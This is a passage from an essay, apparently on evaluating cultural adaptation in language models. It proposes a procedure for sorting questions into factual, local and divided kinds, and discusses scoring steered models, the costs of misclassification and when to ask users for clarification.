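Matching a population's survey replies is an odd way to advise individuals. If 55% of a country supports a policy, the model will tell 55 of every 100 users that the policy is right and 45 that it is wrong, at random. The result is worse for factual questions. A model that matched the German survey replies about the IMF would name the wrong city 59% of the time. It could avoid both problems by reporting the percentages to every user, but its reply would then describe the population rather than advise the user.

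### A procedure for sorting questions

Evaluators can combine these rules with the evidence about consensus models in a series of five questions. This procedure is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Is the user asking what a group does or believes?** If so, the model should report the group's answer, including any division within the group. The cue matters only if it shows which group the user means.
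2. **Does evidence from outside the group settle the answer?** If so, the model should give that answer. A cue can supply a missing detail, such as the country, but local opinion can't change the result.
3. **Do the groups share an answer key?** If they do, the evaluator has no evidence that the model should answer differently for them.
4. **Is the group itself divided?** If its members mostly agree with each other but differ from other groups, the model should usually follow the local answer. If they are divided, it should show the range.
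5. **Does a limit on harm apply?** If so, it overrides local agreement about what people should do. It doesn't change an accurate description of what they do.

The second question comes before the third because evaluators who looked at agreement first could accept a popular mistake before checking the evidence. Consensus models are useful for the third and fourth questions, and for finding the group's answer in the first. They can't replace the medical, legal or other evidence needed for the second question or the moral judgement needed for the fifth.

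Evaluators should also apply the procedure to the question the user means, which isn't always the one they type. "Should I take my shoes off?" looks evaluative, but a visitor to Japan may be asking what people do there. In that case, describing the local custom answers the question. If the user already knows the custom and is asking whether to ignore it, as in the dilemmas that Borah and colleagues studied, describing it won't help.

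### Five cases

Official sources settle the emergency number for each country, so the procedure stops at the second question. The relevant cue is the user's location, not their nationality. For example, an American on holiday in Athens needs 112. An evaluator could test this by giving a model both the user's nationality and location in one prompt. A model that gives this user 911 has adapted to nationality instead of location.

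If a health worker asks what people in Matlab believe causes excessive bleeding, the model should include spirits in its answer. If a relative of a bleeding woman asks what is causing it, the model should rely on medical evidence about possible causes and say that she needs skilled care immediately. The local belief may affect how the model explains this, and the user's location should affect where it tells the family to go for help. Because a cultural cue may call for changing only some parts of a reply, an evaluator has to score the claims separately.

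**Opening a gift.** No outside evidence shows that hosts everywhere should open presents at once or wait. Suppose surveys find that most Indonesians agree on waiting and most Americans agree on opening presents at once. Neither custom does serious harm, so the model should follow the custom of the place or the people involved. If the surveys instead found two customs among Indonesians, perhaps one among older people and another among younger people, the model should mention both. It should also leave the host free to do something else, since a custom gives the host a reason to follow it but doesn't oblige them to.

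Suppose a user asks whether Turkey should restrict headscarves in public buildings. People in Turkey disagree, and facts about existing law and past policies matter but don't settle the question. Naming Turkey should change the history, laws and arguments that the model describes, but it shouldn't make the model adopt whichever view is slightly more popular there. The limit on harm doesn't easily settle the question either, because supporters and opponents of a restriction may both say they are protecting women's freedom. A model can explain that dispute without treating every policy as acceptable. For example, imprisoning women for what they wear would raise a much stronger objection than a dress code for judges.

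**A harmful custom.** Suppose nearly everyone in a community supports cutting girls' genitals, and parents there ask whether to have their daughter cut. A consensus model would find a settled local answer that differs from other groups' answers, so a language model using only the first four questions would follow the custom. The fifth question prevents this because cutting has no health benefits, can cause severe bleeding and infection, and permanently affects a child who can't consent.

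The model should advise against the practice whatever the parents' country. It can still adapt the reply by acknowledging the pressure they may face from relatives, explaining the local law and listing sources of support. If a researcher asks why families in the community continue the practice, the model should report their reasons accurately. Refusing to discuss it would deny the researcher and the parents useful information.

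The limit is harder to apply to less severe customs, such as strict discipline or pressure to marry. OpenAI's 2025 examples, genocide and slavery, don't settle these cases. Evaluators could have several people judge who bears the harm, how serious and reversible it is, and whether those affected can refuse. If the judges disagree, evaluators should record that instead of forcing the question into a category.

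### Scoring a steered model

Once the questions are sorted, each kind needs its own score. On culture-independent questions, the evaluator wants to know whether correct answers survive steering:

stability = correct answers that stay correct / answers that were correct before steering

On settled local questions, the evaluator can score the steered model by the share of its answers that match a local answer key. The key should come from an official source for facts that vary by place, and it can come from a survey of the people concerned for customs.

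Divided questions need a measure of spread. If the evaluator asks the model the same question many times, playing different members of the group, a simple measure is

overlap = Σ min(m, g)

where m is the share of the model's answers that choose an option, g is the share of people who choose it, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a country splits 55–45. A model that always gives the more popular answer has an overlap of .55, while one that splits 50–50 has an overlap of .95. This suits simulated respondents. When the model gives advice in a single reply, the evaluator should instead check whether it describes each major position fairly.

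The next table uses invented numbers to compare two steering methods on a test with 100 questions of each kind. For simplicity, the unsteered model answers all the culture-independent questions correctly.

| Invented scores | No steering | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability on culture-independent questions | 1.00 | .97 | .73 |
| Match on settled local questions | .44 | .68 | .92 |
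| Overlap on divided questions | .60 | .75 | .75 |
| Average | .68 | .80 | .80 |

The methods look equally good on average, but Method B made 27 correct answers wrong and Method A only three. Method B's better results on local customs offset this loss in its average. The transfer-localization plane of Han and colleagues would show the difference because it also scores universal and local questions separately, but it has no separate measure for questions on which people disagree.

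An average also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10% of the test questions were culture-independent, 60% were settled local questions and 30% were divided, Method A would average .73 and Method B .85, so the more harmful method would appear much better. It is safer to set a minimum for stability, reject any method that falls below it, and compare the remaining methods on the other two scores.

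The evaluator should then compare Method B's 27 wrong answers with common mistakes in the target country to distinguish over-adaptation from general damage. The evaluator should also count refusals separately.

Some answers change even without steering, because models often choose their words partly at random. The evaluator should therefore ask the unsteered model each question at least twice. If two of its 100 answers change between runs, Method A's three changes are very weak evidence that steering had an effect.

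As with anchor questions, a small random sample can miss rare errors. If steering corrupts 1% of answers, the evaluator needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted answer. The test should also include questions that people in the target country often get wrong.

### Which sorting error costs more?

Evaluators will sometimes label a culture-independent question as local and reward a model for repeating a popular mistake. If they make the opposite error, they will reward the model for giving everyone the same answer, often the American one.

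The cost depends on the subject. Let p be the probability that a question is culture-independent. Let a be the cost of changing its answer when it should stay the same, and b the cost of keeping the answer when it should change. Keeping the answer has the lower expected cost when

p > b / (a + b)

For a question about haemorrhage, wrongly adopting a local belief might do 99 times as much harm as wrongly ignoring a local difference. The model should then keep its answer if there is more than a 1% chance that the question is culture-independent. For an emergency number, the ratio is reversed, so the model should give the same number everywhere only if it is more than 99% sure that the number doesn't vary. For presents, the two errors are probably about equally harmful, so the model can go with whichever category seems more likely. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why a single rule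 such as "when in doubt, don't adapt" would be dangerous.

Users are also more likely to notice some errors than others. Someone in Jakarta will probably notice if advice suits Chicago instead. But if a model repeats a false belief that the user's family and neighbours already hold, the user has little reason to question it. This is an argument for more care about over-adaptation on questions of fact. The argument is weaker for travellers and recent immigrants, who may not know the local custom well enough to spot bad advice.

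Wrong labels also distort the scores. If five of the 100 questions labelled culture-independent have local answers, a model that adapts perfectly will lose five points for stability, while a model that ignores every cue will lose none. Evaluators can find many of these mistakes by reviewing the questions whose answers changed, which in the invented example means at most 30 questions instead of 100. They should also check a sample of the unchanged answers, because a model that never adapts will give the same answer even when the label is wrong.

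When reviewers can't agree on the labels for some questions, the evaluator can calculate the scores with and without those questions. If a different method scores higher when they are left out, the test hasn't shown which method is better.

### When to ask, and when to give both answers

It is often unclear from a request which place or group the user has in mind. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec, OpenAI's models should cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous request if they can, and ask for clarification as needed. Cultural questions sometimes call for the first approach and sometimes for the second.

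Asking makes sense when only the user can supply the missing detail and a delay does no harm. "Where is the party?" is a short question, and the reply may completely change the advice. If the model's best guess is right with probability c, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − c) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

In the study by Miao and colleagues, the best models reached 80% accuracy with one clue. At that accuracy, a model should ask about the country if a wrong guess would be more than five times as bad as asking an extra question. With two clues, asking would seldom be worthwhile, though the model could still be wrong about whether the user's own country is the relevant one.

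In an emergency, the model shouldn't delay help by asking where the user is. If it can't tell whether the user is in Greece or the United States, it should immediately give both numbers, 112 for Greece and 911 for the United States. Similarly, one sample reply in OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives someone at risk of suicide the American crisis number, with a note that it is for the US, and directs people elsewhere to local services.

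Giving both answers also helps when a prompt doesn't make clear whether it is asking about belief or fact. If asked to say where the IMF is as a typical German would, a model could reply that many Germans would say Geneva, but that it is in Washington DC. The user gets the right answer whichever question they meant. A researcher who needs one-word replies for a simulated survey can ask for the German respondent's answer alone, and "Geneva" is then acceptable because the aim is to reproduce what the respondent would say.

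A reply that includes a belief and a fact has to make clear which is which. "Doctors blame the placenta and local people blame spirits" is accurate about what people believe, but it could leave a frightened relative thinking the two explanations are equally good. But on a divided moral question, the model may have no reason to mark either position as correct.

Developers know less about which of these approaches users prefer. Van Liemt and colleagues asked people whether AI should add a disclaimer, offer several versions or decline when it is unsure how to depict part of a culture. They don't report the answers, only that people considered inaccurate output more harmful than no output. This supports asking about someone's custom rather than guessing. It is a weaker reason to decline a medical question, because a person who needs urgent care can't wait for the model to learn more about their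 culture.
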